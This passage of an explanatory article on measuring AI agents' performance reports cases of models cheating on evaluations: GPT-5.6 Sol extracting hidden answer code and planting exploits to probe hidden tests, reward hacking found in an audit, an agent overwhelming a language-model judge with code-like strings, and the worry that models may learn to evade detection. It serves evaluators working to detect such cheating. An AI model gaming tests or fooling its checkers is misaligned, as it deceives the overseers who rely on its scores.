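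All five models date from 2024 and 2025. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that led Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

### When the model cheats during the test

In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

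The result depended almost entirely on how METR counted those runs.

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure. Doing so puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The figure of over 270 hours is well beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable. METR does not regard any of the three results as a robust measurement.

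The choice of how to count runs with an exploit can also change which method looks better. Suppose method A succeeds in 50 runs without an exploit, fails in 20 without one, and uses an exploit in the other 30. Method B never uses an exploit, and it succeeds in 60 runs and fails in 40. When the evaluator closes the loophole and repeats A's 30 exploit runs, 9 of them succeed.

| Treatment of A's 30 runs | A | B |
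|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 50% | 60% |
| Count as successes | 80% | 60% |
| Exclude | 71% | 60% |
| Rerun without the loophole | 59% | 60% |

Counting exploits as failures estimates how often the agent will do the work as asked. This is the closest to R* when the designer would reject the result, but it can understate the agent's ability, because an agent that used an exploit might also have been able to do the task as asked. Counting exploits as successes gives the score on R, which is useful mainly for showing how much of that score came from exploits.

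Excluding the runs assumes that the remaining ones are typical, and they often aren't, as with the hack-free win rate in Roth and colleagues' games. METR's exclusions removed all the data for several long tasks that would have been especially informative, which is one reason the interval extends to 11,400 hours.

Rerunning gives the best evidence of ability if the evaluator can close the loophole. The evaluator should then repeat every method's runs on the affected tasks. Repeating only the flagged runs gives a method that cheats a second attempt, which it would not get after an honest failure. If the evaluator leaves the loophole open and repeats the task until the agent happens not to use it, the result again describes only the agent's honest runs. A rerun also cannot show how the agent will behave in deployment, where loopholes will still exist.

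Every way of handling exploits, except counting them as successes, relies on detecting them. METR detects them with automated monitors, which its *February 2026 progress report* says METR has improved. If a monitor misses 10 exploits by method A, those runs still count as successes for A, even when the evaluator counts cheating as failure.

Some cases also remain unclear after inspection. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a model for workplace agents, confirms reward hacking only when its auditors can link a specific action to manipulation of the evaluation. They label cases with missing evidence "unknown" and leave them for human review. An evaluator can show how much the unknown cases affect the score by calculating it twice, once counting all of them as hacking and once counting none.

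A lower rate of detected cheating can also be ambiguous. In December 2026, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) described a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. METR had warned in its GPT-5.6 Sol report that much less visible misbehaviour in future models could mean they had learned to evade detection. Planted exploits that automatically record their use can help show whether models are cheating less or hiding it better, at least for the kinds of exploit the evaluators thought to plant.

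### Failures too rare for the sample

A high average success rate can hide a rare failure, such as the skipped database backup, that outweighs all the successes. A small test can easily miss this kind of failure. If one run in 500 destroys a customer's data, a random check of 100 runs has an 82 percent chance of missing every such run.

If n independent checks find no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95 percent confidence. After 100 clean checks, the rate could be as high as about 3 percent. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean checks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly notes that the absence of observed failures in its own tests does not establish reliability across settings.

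A warning signal that is easy to compute can direct checks to runs where failures are likely. Suppose a monitor marks 40 of 1,000 runs as suspicious, and reviewers inspect all 40 plus 60 of the other 960. They find 6 severe failures among the suspicious runs and none among the other 60. The best estimate of the overall failure rate is 0.6 percent, but the 900 uninspected runs could still contain about 46 more failures. The monitor helps reviewers find examples, but it can't establish that the overall rate is low unless the evaluator knows how many failures it misses.

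Repeated runs of one task are also weaker evidence than the same number of runs on different tasks. The audit in *Occamy-1.0* confirmed 4 cases of hacking in 4,352 runs, a rate of 0.09 percent. If the runs were independent, the 95 percent interval would be about 0.03 to 0.24 percent. But all four cases came from repeated runs of the same task, so the rate depends largely on how many tasks in the set have a defect that allows hacking. An evaluator can allow for this by resampling whole tasks instead of single runs when calculating the interval.

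### When the reviewer is fooled

The estimates so far assume that the expensive check is always right. If reviewers in the first example recognised only 15 of the 20 false passes, the corrected estimate would be 65 percent instead of 60. Further checks by the same reviewers would narrow the interval around 65 percent without correcting the error.

The risk is greatest if the agent trained against a similar reviewer. *Gaia2*, a benchmark for AI agents, has a checker that relies partly on a language model judge. When its developers used this checker as a training reward, the agent learned to put strings resembling increasingly complex code into its actions. *Gaia2* (2026) reports that these strings overwhelmed the judge, which then accepted wrong results. An extra check on the style of the agent's output stopped this exploit. If the developers had also used the original judge to inspect a random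 sample of runs, it would have accepted the same wrong results, leaving no errors to correct for.

Reviewers can also apply an incomplete standard. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) measured the errors of several automatic checkers before using them in training. Leaving out one important rule changed about 10 percent of all decisions, and an audit without the complete rules could not have detected the change.

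Replacing human reviewers with a stronger model does not always work. In METR's November 2026 tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Evaluators can test the reviewers by mixing in runs whose true status they already know. *Gaia2* tested its checker this way, by altering correct solutions in ways known to either keep them valid or make them invalid. If human reviewers catch 75 percent of the planted false passes and find 15 in the real sample, this suggests that the sample contains about 20, assuming the planted cases are as hard to spot as the real ones. Exploits that an agent learned in training may be harder to spot, so it is worth planting some from earlier training runs and having a specialist inspect a few passing runs in much greater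 depth.

### What a report should state

- What the cheap score measures, what counts as true success, and who or what judged it.
- The number of tasks, runs and training seeds for each method, and how the evaluator chose the checkpoint.
- How many runs of each method reviewers checked, and each run's chance of selection.
- The number of true passes, false passes, true failures and false failures among the checked runs, separately for each method.
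- The uncorrected and corrected scores, with intervals and a statement of whether these cover variation between tasks, seeds, reviewers or all three.
- The difference between methods with its own interval, and whether both methods attempted the same tasks.
- How the evaluator detected exploits, the number of confirmed and unclear cases, the rule for scoring them, whether the evaluator chose that rule before seeing the results, and the scores under the other rules.
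- Every severe failure, and the highest rate of such failures that the data cannot rule out.
- How reviewers performed on runs whose true status the evaluator knew, and how often they disagreed with each other.
- Whether the agents could revise their work after feedback, and whether people usually can on the same tasks.
- Who could change or block the report. METR, for example, disclosed that OpenAI had to approve its post on GPT-5.6 Sol, and said that it had not changed its conclusions as a result.
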